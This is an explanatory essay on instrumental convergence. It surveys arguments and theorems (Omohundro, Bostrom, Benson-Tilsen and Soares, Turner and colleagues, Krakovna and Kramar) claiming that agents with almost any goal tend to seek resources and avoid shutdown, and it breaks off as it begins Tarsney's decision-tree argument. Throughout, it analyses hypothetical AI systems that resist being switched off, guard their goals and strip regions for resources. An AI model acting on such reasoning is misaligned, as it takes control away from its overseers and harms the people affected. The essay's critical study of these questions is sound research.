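# Instrumental convergence toward resources, and how much its pressure weighs as a reason

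## What is a means that serves almost every goal?

Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that agents with very different goals will tend to want the same few means, because those means help with nearly any goal. The usual examples are money, energy, raw materials, computing capacity and power over other people. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the hypothesis its present form between 2008 and 2012. Both were writing about advanced AI, but the idea applies to any agent that plans. Researchers who fear catastrophe from AI rely heavily on it. It also raises the philosophical question of whether a person has a reason to get something simply because it would help her whatever she wanted.

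Suppose three people apply for the same grant of £10,000. Ruth wants the organ in her village church to play again. Tomasz wants to know whether a beetle last seen in 1931 still lives in the hills above his town. Ines wants to record the remaining speakers of her grandmother's dialect. Their goals are unrelated, and someone who knew only that Ruth had applied could not guess that her goal involved an organ.

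Ruth's final goal, meaning something she wants for its own sake, is a playing organ. The grant is an instrumental goal, which she wants because it helps with something else. If an organ builder did the whole repair for free, she would lose interest in the grant unless she had another use for the money. If she lost the grant, she would still want the organ to play. One instrumental goal can also serve another, as when she wants money to buy leather and leather to mend the bellows. The same thing can be a final goal for one person and an instrumental goal for another, as money is for a miser and for Ruth.

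A convergent instrumental goal is one that helps achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Resources here are all-purpose means such as money, energy, matter, computing capacity and access to places or systems. Power is the ability to bring about a range of outcomes, and having resources is one way to have it.

Whether Ruth should apply for the grant depends on the odds. Decision theorists represent how strongly an agent prefers each outcome with a number, called its utility. An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. In Ruth's case, a playing organ has a utility of 1 and a silent one has a utility of 0. If she starts work today with her own savings, she has a 30% chance of success. If she first spends a month on the application, she has a 50% chance of winning the grant. Her chance of success is then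 80% with the grant and 20% without it, since she has lost a month.

- Start today: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.30
- Apply first: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50

So she does better to apply. Organs enter the calculation only as the label on the outcome worth 1. If that label is changed to "the beetle turns up" and the probabilities stay the same, Tomasz gets the same answer. The case for instrumental convergence depends on this substitution, so it assumes that the probabilities stay roughly the same when the goal changes. That assumption is false for some goals. For example, £10,000 doesn't help a man whose final goal is to live without possessions.

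### If the goal could be anything

Ruth, Tomasz and Ines are all human, so anyone who meets them can guess a good deal about what they want. It is much harder to guess what an artificial mind wants. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defended the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. That skill would be as useful to a machine that wanted only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay as to one that wanted to cure malaria.

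He acknowledges that a very simple system may not have room for a complicated goal, and that an intelligent system with an urgent desire to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis is only about what is possible. It doesn't cover which goals engineers are likely to build into machines, or how hard any particular goal would be to instil.

The orthogonality thesis claims only that being good at planning is not enough to make an agent give up mistaken goals. It leaves open whether some goals are mistaken, or even irrational. One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would see what is worth wanting and come to want it. The objection fails if David Hume was right that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, but Bostrom's reply does not depend on Hume. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs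 produced, or it might be extremely intelligent and still never form the motivating beliefs. Bostrom also borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way except when they will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this man irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could be an excellent planner either way.

If a system's designers knew how to give it a particular goal, one can expect it to pursue that goal. If engineers copied it from a human brain, one can expect something like human motives, though Bostrom warns that the copying might corrupt them. Without such information about where the goal came from, one can reason only from what would help with almost any goal. Even then the forecast is limited, since Bostrom claims only that the agent would pursue the useful means, and a very clever agent might do so in ways that no observer had thought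 of.

### Usefulness, pursuit and reasons

Convergent pressure is the pull toward resources and power that comes from their usefulness for almost any goal. The term can mean at least three things: that resources would help an agent, that agents will pursue them, or that agents have a reason to pursue them. It is easy to move from one claim to another without noticing, and quite a lot of the disagreement in this field comes from people doing so at different points.

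An agent won't always pursue a resource that would be useful to it. Ruth may never hear of the grant, or she may hear of it and sensibly ignore it. Suppose the money would raise her chance of success only to 35%, with everything else as before. The grant would still help, since her chance today is 30%. But applying now would give her a chance of 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.275, which is worse than starting at once. Trying to get the money would therefore hurt her project, even though having it would help. Such cases are not unusual, because getting a resource usually requires giving something up.

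People's behaviour fits the same pattern. More money would be useful to nearly everyone, but *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that while most people sometimes pursue it, far fewer would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks total and permanent control over humanity. The same paper collects definitions of instrumental convergence by Adam Bales and colleagues, by Leonard Dung, and by Richard Ngo with Bales, all of which concern only whether certain means are useful. Bostrom goes further, claiming that the usefulness of certain means implies that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. That is a substantial inference, and it needs premises about what the agent knows, what it would have to give up to pursue those means, and what else it cares about.

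In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of final goals. But he doubts how much the claim helps predict what an agent will do, because without substantive information about the agent's goals, we often can't tell which of its options would give it more power. He thinks the claim predicts more when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

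An agent can tend to pursue something without craving it. Most adults in modern societies file a tax return, though they have no urge to, because not filing brings trouble that would interfere with many other things they want. An observer could predict this while knowing very little about their final goals. Bostrom uses the example to explain why he dislikes Omohundro's word "drive", which suggests an urge that willpower might resist.

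An agent can also pursue something it has no reason to pursue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a woman who wants a gin and tonic and reaches for a bottle that she believes contains gin but that actually contains petrol. Her plan is consistent with her beliefs, but the petrol is of no use to her. On the view that reasons depend on how things actually are, she has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it.

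In the harder case, a madman wants above all to set off a nuclear war, and he knows that pressing a certain button will do it. Pressing the button is useful for his goal, and he will press it if he can. Some philosophers hold that what a person has reason to do depends on what he desires, and on that view it seems he ought to press it. Others tie reasons to what is independently valuable, and on their view it presumably isn't true that he ought to. Money that helped him reach the button would also be useful to him, and he would pursue it, but philosophers would disagree in the same way about whether he had any reason to raise it.

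### Reasons and how much they weigh

"Reason" here means a normative reason, a consideration that counts in favour of an act, whether or not the agent acts on it. A motivating reason is one the agent does act on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who taxes sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason for introducing it. If she introduces it because her husband sells low-sugar drinks, his profits are her motivating reason, but they don't justify the tax as policy.

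A pro tanto reason counts in favor of an action, but other reasons can outweigh it. The fact that a joke is funny is a pro tanto reason to tell it, and the fact that it will embarrass someone at the table is a pro tanto reason to keep quiet. If the embarrassment matters more, one ought to keep quiet, even though the joke's being funny is still a reason to tell it.

The weight of a reason is how much it counts against opposing reasons. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons*, Sarah has promised to visit her mother but would find it more restful to stay at home. If she is only a little tired, the promise outweighs her reason to stay home. The stakes can also change the verdict. It is presumably wrong to kill an innocent person to save two strangers, but presumably permissible if doing so would save a billion. Some facts matter without having any weight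 of their own. If someone forced Sarah to make the promise, the coercion may cancel her reason to keep it rather than count against that reason. Some philosophers doubt that reasons are enough like objects on scales for the comparison to be very useful, but we can ask how much a consideration matters without settling that dispute.

The weight of a reason is a different quantity from expected utility, although people describe both as "how strongly something counts". Ruth's figures of 0.50 and 0.30 measure how well each option serves a preference she already has, and they would be the same if she wanted something pointless or cruel. Whether she has a weighty reason to apply is a question about what she ought to do, and answering it takes a further argument beyond the arithmetic. Some philosophers think that argument is short because a person's desires supply her reasons. Others look for it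 in the nature of agency, and others think that for some goals no such argument exists.

### Rawls's primary goods

The idea that certain things serve almost any plan is older than the debate about machines. Thomas Hobbes built part of his political theory on it in the seventeenth century, and John Rawls made it central to twentieth-century political philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) asked which principles people would choose for their society if none of them knew their class, their talents or even what they considered worth pursuing in life. He called this condition the veil of ignorance. It is meant to make the choice fair, since people can't tilt the rules in their own favor without knowing their own circumstances.

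The veil also creates a difficulty much like the one about unknown minds, because a person who doesn't know her own goals seems unable to tell which rules would benefit her. Rawls's answer was primary goods. The revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999) describes these as things "that every rational man is presumed to want", which normally have a use whatever his plan of life. The main ones that a society distributes are rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and Rawls later adds a sense of one's own worth. Health and intelligence are also primary goods, though social institutions have less direct control over them. People behind the veil can rank the available rules by preferring more of these goods to less.

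Rawls admits that some people, once they learn who they are, may turn out not to want more, "for religious or other reasons". He replies that nobody will force them to accept the extra. This works for his purposes, but it assumes that people can turn down an unwanted surplus without losing anything. Ruth has to spend her month before she finds out whether she has won the grant. An agent who must work, wait or fight for resources cannot assume that aiming for more will leave them no worse off.

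Rawls also used primary goods to compare how well off people are. Utilitarians, who want institutions to produce the greatest total or average happiness, need a way to compare one person's happiness with another's. Rawls instead compared people's expected shares of primary goods, regardless of how much satisfaction they got from them. This suited his difference principle, which says that inequalities of wealth and authority must benefit the people who have least. To apply it, one has to identify the worst-off group and judge what would improve its share, without computing total happiness. So Rawls treated the general usefulness of these goods as a basis for sharing them out. He did not conclude that each person has a reason to amass as much as possible, and his principles restrict what anyone may claim.

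Rawls later thought he had first explained primary goods badly, because he left it unclear whether something counts as one only because of human psychology or partly because of a moral ideal of the person. In the preface to the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, he chose the ideal and defined primary goods as what people need as free and equal citizens, who have a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity to form, revise and pursue their own idea of a good life. This definition grounds the list more firmly in a theory of justice, but it also limits the kinds of agents the list applies to. A machine built to count grains of sand need have neither capacity, so anyone who expects it to want resources has to argue from its goal and circumstances alone.

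## Why would an agent with almost any goal want more resources?

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, set out to show that an AI system with a harmless goal can still behave harmfully. His usual example is a robot that wants only to win at chess. In a later version of the argument, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he gives the robot a utility function that rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. Money and computers don't appear in it. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

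1. The robot picks whichever available plan it expects to win the most games.
2. Working out chess moves takes computation, and computation takes hardware, energy and time. Money helps too, since it buys chess books and lessons.
3. So some plan that begins by getting more hardware or money will win more games in the long run than any plan that doesn't.
4. The same holds for most other goals, because almost everything an agent could bring about takes matter, energy, space and time.

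Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a system whose goal is to prove mathematical theorems. It could spend money on research assistants or on computers to search for proofs.

The third step is the easiest to get wrong, because it compares whole plans. Getting extra hardware has to beat the best plan that does without it, and Ruth's month of form-filling showed that it can fail to. Omohundro thinks a capable system will usually find that getting more resources is the better plan, and that the advantage grows the earlier it starts, since it can use the resources for longer and claim them before anyone else does. He also describes how the system would divide what it gets. If another £100 of computing would win the robot three more games and another £100 of lessons would win it one, it should move money from lessons to computing until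 the last pound spent on each does equal good. Nothing in the utility function counts against stealing the money, though whether theft would help the robot win more games depends on who else is around.

In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro argued that we should expect a machine to choose plans in this way because any other pattern of choice leaves it open to losing resources for nothing. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can drive round the loop forever, burning fuel without ever ending up better off by her own standards. A system that can rewrite itself would have an incentive to remove such flaws wherever the repair takes few enough resources. Bostrom is less convinced by a similar argument about inconsistent probabilities, because an agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker, or that refuses all bets, loses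 little by keeping a few incoherent beliefs, and fixing them takes effort. The case for resource-seeking probably survives this objection, because it only needs an agent that is fairly good at telling better plans from worse ones.

*Instrumental convergence*, an article on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment, says that a program must also understand that it is a program and that it does better on more hardware before it will see computing power as useful. A chess engine whose only options are chess moves can't plan to buy a processor. The article adds that a system without this understanding could end up behaving similarly if programmers add hardware, the system does better, and training reinforces whatever led to the addition.

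### Survival and self-improvement

Bostrom calls instrumental goals convergent when "their attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across many final goals and situations. He names five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, thinking better, having better technology, and acquiring resources.

Survival, resources and an unchanged goal support one another. The chess robot can use its resources only until someone scraps it, and it can use them to protect itself with backup copies and defences. If someone changes its goal to winning at draughts, it will use everything it has saved for that instead. None of this requires a fear of death. For software that can copy itself, it may not matter which copy survives, as long as one with the same goal does.

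Self-improvement can either weaken or strengthen an agent's reason to acquire resources. A robot that doubles the speed of its search algorithm gains about as much as it would from doubling its hardware, so better design can partly replace acquisition. But better technology also makes more things worth acquiring. Sunlight falling on an asteroid is useless to an agent that can't build a collector there. Bostrom relies on this point to answer the idea that a machine with no rivals would stop at a modest level of wealth. He grants that people accumulate possessions largely for status, mates and influence, none of which such a machine would need, but replies that with mature technology it could use matter and energy for almost any goal.

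He also admits that an agent doesn't always benefit from thinking better. The larva of the sea squirt swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its own brain. An agent with reliable advisers may likewise have little use for more intelligence of its own. Bales and colleagues also cite Peter Salib's argument that an AI system might avoid improving itself because it couldn't control the goals of its improved successor.

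### Buying the ticket without enjoying it

Arbital's article points out that people on an aeroplane needn't enjoy buying tickets, since they bought them to get somewhere. Similarly, a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, would gather steel to make paperclips, without valuing steel for its own sake. If it did value steel that way, it might hoard it instead of using it, and make fewer paperclips.

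An agent will give up a useful resource when doing so serves its goal better than keeping it. A strong chess program tends to protect its pawns, but it has no rule requiring this and will sacrifice one to force mate. A paperclip maximizer wouldn't tear down a working factory for scrap while it still needed the factory to make paperclips. A prediction that an agent will seek resources is therefore more reliable for its behavior over a long period than for what it will do with a particular resource on a particular day.

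The article also warns against comparing a strategy with doing nothing. If you want to be in San Francisco, buying a $20,000 plane ticket is better than staying at home, but buying the ticket from someone else for $400 is better still. A strategy as broad as "get more resources" is hard to beat because the alternative is to get none. The argument weakens as a writer specifies more exactly what the agent will do, because a specific strategy such as "get more resources by mining them with pickaxes" is easy to beat.

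Arbital's standard for "almost any goal" is informal. It covers every utility function that can be written as a program of between 20 and 1,000 bits, except those too hard to compute. A strategy counts as convergent if it appears that agents with at least 90% of these functions would favour it. The threshold is arbitrary and the judgement is made by eye; theorems about randomly drawn goals are meant to improve on this. None of this implies that gathering resources is good, or that engineers will build an agent with a typical goal from this set, since they might deliberately build an exception.

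### A world divided into regions

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned the informal argument into a model. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, divide the world into *n* regions, each of which is in some state. At every step the agent allots resources to the regions, and what it has allotted to a region limits what it can do there. Its acts change the region's state. They may also yield new resources, which it can then spend anywhere. The agent scores each region separately and adds up the scores:

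U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the state of region *i* when the agent finishes, and Uᵢ is how much the agent values that state. The agent chooses the feasible plan with the highest total value across regions. It is indifferent to region *i* if Uᵢ is the same whatever happens there.

In the paper, a "cheap lunch" is a series of acts in one region where every act gives back all the resources that went into it and at least one act yields something new. Read strictly, this definition excludes the paper's own example of solar panels, which take energy to make and return it later, unless making the panels and getting the energy back count as a single act.

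Benson-Tilsen and Soares's main result concerns a region to which the agent is indifferent. Let *u* be the best total the agent can reach in the other regions without anything from this one. Suppose actions in this region could supply resources that let the agent do better than *u* elsewhere, without using anything it needs elsewhere at the time. Then every optimal plan takes new resources from the region. Another theorem covers an agent that does care about the region. Let Δuᵢ be the difference in value, to the agent, between the region's best and worst states. If the improvement elsewhere is greater than Δuᵢ, every optimal plan still takes resources from the region. The proofs are short, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious will find the theorems trivial.

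Suppose Bostrom's imaginary machine that counts the sand on Boracay has 4 units of energy, and the island has two regions, the beach and the forest behind it. Counting a plot of beach uses 1 unit, and the machine values each counted plot at 1. It can clear the forest in a single operation that uses 1 unit and yields 7. If it leaves the forest alone, it counts 4 plots. If it clears the forest first, it has 4 − 1 + 7 = 10 units and counts 10 plots. Let *w* be how much more it values the forest standing than cleared.

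| Value of the standing forest (*w*) | Total if it leaves the forest | Total if it clears the forest | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 | clear |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | clear |
| 8 | 12 | 10 | leave |

Clearing the forest gains the machine 6 on the beach, so it clears the forest whenever *w* is below 6. With *w* = 2, it destroys the forest even though it values it. With *w* = 8, the theorem no longer applies because 6 is less than 8, and the sums show that the forest is safe.

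It is safe, though, only because *w* attaches to the forest exactly as it stands. If the machine instead valued the number of coconut palms, it would have a motive to dig up everything else and plant palms. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make this point with a toy world called the Bit Universe, where each region is a row of cells marked 0 or 1. The agent can permanently ruin a cell by burning it for one unit of energy, or use a unit to flip a cell. It wants 1s, and wants them more in some regions than in others. If it cares nothing for a region, and enough cells elsewhere start at 0, it burns all of that region's cells or all but one. If it does care about a region, it burns the 0s there or flips them to 1s, leaving at most one 0. It may even burn a 1 to get the energy to flip a 0 in a region where it values 1s three times as much. People living in a region would therefore need the machine's preferences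 to be close to their own, not just for it to have preferences about the region.

### What the model leaves out

The main theorems guarantee only that the agent takes something from the region. It strips the region almost completely because of the particular payoffs in the Bit Universe, where every cell is fuel and the agent always has a use for more. The model also assumes that extra resources never hurt the agent, since storing them uses nothing up and a growing stockpile doesn't alarm the neighbours.

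Because the agent scores only the final state, region by region, it can object only to the results of theft, not to theft itself. An agent that cared how it got its resources would need a different utility function, or a final state that included a record of what it had done.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares list several limits of their model. Literal maximization would require something close to omniscience, so the model shows what an agent would do if it could work out how, but doesn't show when a real algorithm with limited computing power would start doing it. The agent is also outside the world it acts on, so the model represents its survival and thinking only crudely. The model can include other agents only on the assumption that the main agent can already predict their responses.

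Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects more fundamentally that the model yields a claim about trade-offs between values, which doesn't really draw on instrumental convergence. Whether the sand counter clears the forest depends on *w*, and no theorem determines *w*. He seems right about agents that care about the region. His objection is weaker when *w* is 0, because the agent's other values can then be anything that the extra resources would serve, which is the case Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind. Thorstad can still ask why anyone should expect an advanced system to be indifferent to the places where people live, since the model doesn't explain this.

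### When more isn't worth getting

An agent's incentive to acquire resources depends first on whether its goal can always be served a little better. According to Arbital's article, an agent will use every joule it can reach if, for any plan, there is a better plan that uses one more joule. Making paperclips meets this condition, since there could always be another paperclip. Keeping a single button pressed for as long as possible also meets it, though less obviously, because another star's worth of energy might raise the chance of success from 0.999 to 0.9999.

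Any gain, however small, meets the condition, but the size of the gain matters a great deal. Suppose the beach has only 5 plots. The sand counter can count 4 of them with the energy it has, so clearing the forest now gains 1 instead of 6. With *w* = 2, leaving the forest gives 4 + 2 = 6 and clearing it gives 5. The machine therefore leaves the forest standing, although it values the forest no more than it did in the case where it cleared it.

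Diminishing returns have a similar effect. Suppose the beach is large again, but each plot is worth half as much as the one before (1, then 0.5, then 0.25). Four plots are worth 1.875 in total and ten are worth about 1.998. The six extra plots add only 0.123, so a *w* of 0.2 is enough to protect the forest. A machine that doesn't care about the forest still clears it in both cases, because even a small gain is better than none. An easily satisfied goal therefore changes little about what an indifferent agent does, but it allows a fairly weak competing concern to outweigh the gain from more resources.

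Bostrom considers a machine that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check the count repeatedly. Say there is an 8% chance that something is wrong, and each check, with any repair it calls for, halves what remains. The checks add 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 percentage points to its chance of success. If each check also carries a 0.75-point risk of damaging a paperclip, the machine stops after three. If the risk falls to 0.001 points, it stops after twelve. If checking has no downside and the machine has nothing better to do, it never stops checking or acquiring resources for more checks. Even then, all the resources in the universe can't be worth more than 8 points to it, so any other concern worth more than that would be enough to stop it. Arbital's article suggests that designers could get such a machine to take only the minimum by combining a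 task it can finish within bounded space, time and effort with a penalty for large effects on the world. According to the article, most goals will probably lack both features unless someone builds them in.

Acquiring resources also has to yield more than it uses. If clearing the forest used 3 units of energy and yielded 2, the sand counter would count 3 plots instead of 4, so it should leave the forest alone. Bostrom thinks an advanced agent would use very little to acquire more. It could begin settling much of the observable universe by launching a single self-copying space probe, as long as nobody else lives there. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet might then send one to gather material for computers and defences. Expansion may be a waste for agents without such technology, and a latecomer may find that rivals have already taken everything.

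The physicist Frank Tipler has argued that space holds so much that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that a large supply elsewhere isn't enough, because the machines would still gain by taking the Earth's resources too, unless doing so used more resources than it yielded. They doubt that it would, since each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and carries, on average, about 100 million joules in living matter. Their reply is fair for an indifferent agent that can always use more, but poor for one that has almost nothing left to gain from more resources.

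Finally, acquiring resources takes time, so it helps only if the agent has enough time left to use them. Suppose the sand counter can either count one plot a day or spend three days building solar panels and then count three plots a day. Over 4 days, it counts 4 plots without the panels and 3 with them. Over 10 days, it counts 10 without them and 21 with them. Building the panels gives a higher count only if the agent has more than four and a half days. This limit doesn't apply in the Bit Universe, because its proofs assume that the agent can add more steps to any plan.

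Impatience, like a short deadline, can make gathering resources first a worse choice. If a plot counted tomorrow is worth half as much as one counted today, even a machine that runs forever gets a total of 2 from counting at once and only 0.75 from building panels first. If each day is worth 90% of the one before, the totals are 10 and about 21.9, so building panels first is better. Bostrom points out that steady discounting won't end an expansion once it is under way. The resources gained from a probe launched a hundred million years from now are worth almost nothing today, but the resources used for the launch are discounted by the same factor.

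## What do the mathematical theorems about power-seeking prove?

Arbital's article relies on informal judgement about whether a strategy would suit 90% of possible goals. A theorem can replace that judgement with a count, but someone must first decide which goals to count and how to define power. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) made both decisions for reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from numerical rewards.

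The theorems model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. The world is always in one of a finite number of states, and at each step the agent picks an action. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the action. A reward function, which represents the agent's final goal, assigns each state a number that the agent receives whenever it is in that state.

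A reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ (gamma) is a discount rate between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The closer γ is to 1, the more patient the agent. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

### One door on the left and three on the right

In a simple model, a robot stands in a corridor with an anteroom at each end. The left anteroom leads only to a room where a technician switches the robot off. The right anteroom leads to a kitchen, a library and a greenhouse. The robot can't turn back, and it stays for good in whichever of the four rooms it enters. Being switched off is a state like any other, so its reward can be high or low, and the robot keeps receiving that reward at every later step.

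Suppose the reward of each state is drawn independently from the same distribution, say uniformly between 0 and 1. A very patient robot's choice depends almost entirely on the reward of the room it ends up in. Each of the four rooms is equally likely to be the best, and three of them are on the right, so an optimal robot turns right under three-quarters of the reward functions, even though nobody designed it to avoid being switched off. A very impatient robot compares only the two anterooms, so it turns right under half of them.

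To measure power, Turner and colleagues start from a view common among philosophers, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They ask how well an agent in a given state would do on average across many reward functions if it acted optimally for each one:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for state *s*, and V\*(s, γ) is the highest expected total discounted reward the agent can get from *s*. E is the average over a distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in *s*, which the agent can't affect. The fraction in front stops the number from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient.

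From the left anteroom, the robot can only move to the switched-off state. If that state has reward *r*, the robot gets *r* at every later step, which adds up to γr/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves *r*, whose average is 1/2, so the left anteroom has a POWER of 1/2. From the right anteroom, the robot picks the best of three rooms. The largest of three uniform draws between 0 and 1 averages 3/4, so the right anteroom has a POWER of 3/4. This POWER is a different quantity from the robot's three-in-four chance of turning right. If the rewards ran from 0 to 10, the POWER would be 7.5, but the chance would still be three in four.

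### What "most" means

POWER depends on the distribution of reward functions. If the distribution contains only goals that reward being switched off, the left anteroom has more POWER. Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each reward function with its permutations, the reward functions produced by shuffling the same numbers among the states.

The rewards 10, 5, 3 and 0 can be assigned to the four rooms in 24 ways, and 6 of these put the 10 on the left. Turner and colleagues say that a claim holds for "most" reward functions if, whichever reward function one starts with, at least as many of its permutations support the claim as oppose it. This is weaker than the usual meaning of "most", because a tie is enough. They add a condition, roughly that one side offers something worthwhile that has no counterpart on the other, which ensures that at least one reward function does not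 produce a tie.

The proofs swap the rewards of two outcomes. If being switched off has the highest reward under one reward function, swapping that reward with the kitchen's gives another function under which the patient robot turns right. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many favour the right as the left.

One of the two main theorems is about keeping options open. Suppose one action leaves the agent every option that another action would, once the states are relabelled, and perhaps more. Suppose too that the agent can't get onto either action's branch later by another route. Then for most reward functions, at any discount rate, the first action is at least as likely to be optimal and leads to at least as much POWER. The robot's corridor satisfies these conditions.

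The other theorem covers agents that maximize their average reward over an endless future. A destination is a state or cycle of states that such an agent can stay in forever. The agent tends to end up in the larger of two sets of destinations if the larger set contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one and neither set shares states with any of the remaining destinations that matter.

Such an agent therefore tends not to settle in any one particular state if it has others to choose from, whether that state is being on a certain spot on the kitchen floor or being switched off. A robot can still cross that spot on its way somewhere else, but it can't go anywhere after being switched off, so it tends to avoid being switched off altogether. In the video game Pac-Man, where ghosts kill the player, most reward functions make it optimal in this sense to avoid immediate death, including reward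 functions that have nothing to do with the game's score.

"Power" here mostly means having options. Turner and colleagues note that by the same reasoning, a robot moving through a room with a vase will tend not to smash the vase straight away, since breaking it would leave the robot fewer options. Resources and other agents don't appear in either theorem. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but they say they don't yet understand formally when seeking POWER takes power away from anyone else.

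Even when there is only one agent, the action that leads to more POWER isn't always the one more likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues built a small environment where going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with a POWER of 2/3. But north-east is optimal with probability 2/3, because for most reward functions the northern route is a detour. POWER is an average over goals, so a few goals for which a state is very valuable can raise it, while the probability that an action is optimal depends only on how many goals it is best for.

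The formula also assumes that the agent finds the best policy. By that standard, anyone choosing lottery numbers has the power to win, since some choice of numbers would win. Turner and colleagues therefore offer a second version of POWER, based on the best policy the agent knows. In their example, the left branch has two destinations that are easy to find. The right branch has three, but two of them each require one particular action out of an astronomical number. If each destination's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the right branch has more POWER by the original formula (3/4 against 2/3). By the second version, an agent that hasn't found those two actions has more POWER on the left (2/3 against 1/2).

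The count also gives every shuffle of the rewards equal weight, though engineers don't choose reward functions by shuffling. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that it may be hard to specify a reward function without the bad incentives. They may be right, but that is a claim about engineering that the theorems can't prove or disprove.

### Agents that are trained or imperfect

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop the assumption that the agent acts optimally. They require only that changing the agent's settings, such as its utility function or the rewards that engineers use in training, can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. They call this property retargetability.

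In their simplest example, Pac-Man can be killed by a ghost, reach a cherry or reach an apple. If death has a utility of 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, he goes to the ghost. Swapping death's utility with the cherry's or the apple's makes him stay alive. In general, suppose every setting that leads to the smaller set of outcomes has *n* rearrangements that lead to the larger set, with no overlap between the groups of rearrangements. Then at least *n* times as many settings lead to the larger set. For the patient robot *n* is 3, so the theorem guarantees the three-to-one ratio, which "most" alone did not guarantee.

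An agent that picks one of Pac-Man's three endings at random also meets the condition, and it survives two times in three even though it has no goal that survival would serve. The theorem therefore covers more than instrumental convergence, since it requires only a larger set of outcomes and a way of choosing that doesn't favour the smaller set. An agent that always goes to the ghost, whatever its settings, fails the condition.

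The result also depends on what the shuffled rewards are attached to. Suppose a player in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge has five possible first moves and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If the rewards are attached to the moves, four out of five shuffles favour some other move, and the player dies. If they are attached to where the player ends up, most shuffles favour the ladder, because staying alive lets the player reach many more endings. Turner and Tadepalli consider an agent rewarded for its moves less worrying and less useful.

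In the same game, no choice of rewards gets DQN, an older learning algorithm, out of the first room. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, can probably be redirected to the rooms beyond by changing the rewards. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable, since a useful method has to work for many tasks.

Training also narrows the range of goals an agent might have. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) examine how much of the result still holds for trained agents. They assume that the agent learns a reward function under which its behaviour in training was optimal. Usually, many reward functions fit. In the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit equally well. When experimenters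 moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end.

Next, the trained agent arrives in an unfamiliar state where one action shuts it down. Training did not constrain the rewards for the states it can reach from there, so they can be swapped without contradicting the agent's behavior in training. In this model, the agent collects the shutdown state's reward only once but can revisit some other states repeatedly. If shutting down was the best choice, swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of a state the agent can revisit makes staying on better. With *n* such revisitable states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or at least 90% when *n* is nine.

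Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, and that this goal is drawn at random from those that fit its training. They also assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that the agent is patient, and that it can't get back from the new state to any state it saw in training. Rewards are never negative, which matters because an agent facing only losses might prefer to stop. The result depends heavily on the random draw. If training favours goals that extend to new situations in a way the designers would recognise, we can't learn much about which goal the agent will have by counting every goal that fits. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* argues that theorems of this family don't support a forecast of human disempowerment.

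### Tarsney's decision trees

Tarsney objects that the earlier theorems assume too much about the agent's goals and environment to establish convergence in Bostrom's broad sense. Those built on Markov decision processes assume that the agent adds up discounted rewards step by step, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume a world divided into regions. He instead uses a finite decision tree with at least three possible outcomes. At some points in the tree the agent chooses, at others chance decides with known probabilities, and each branch ends in a final outcome.

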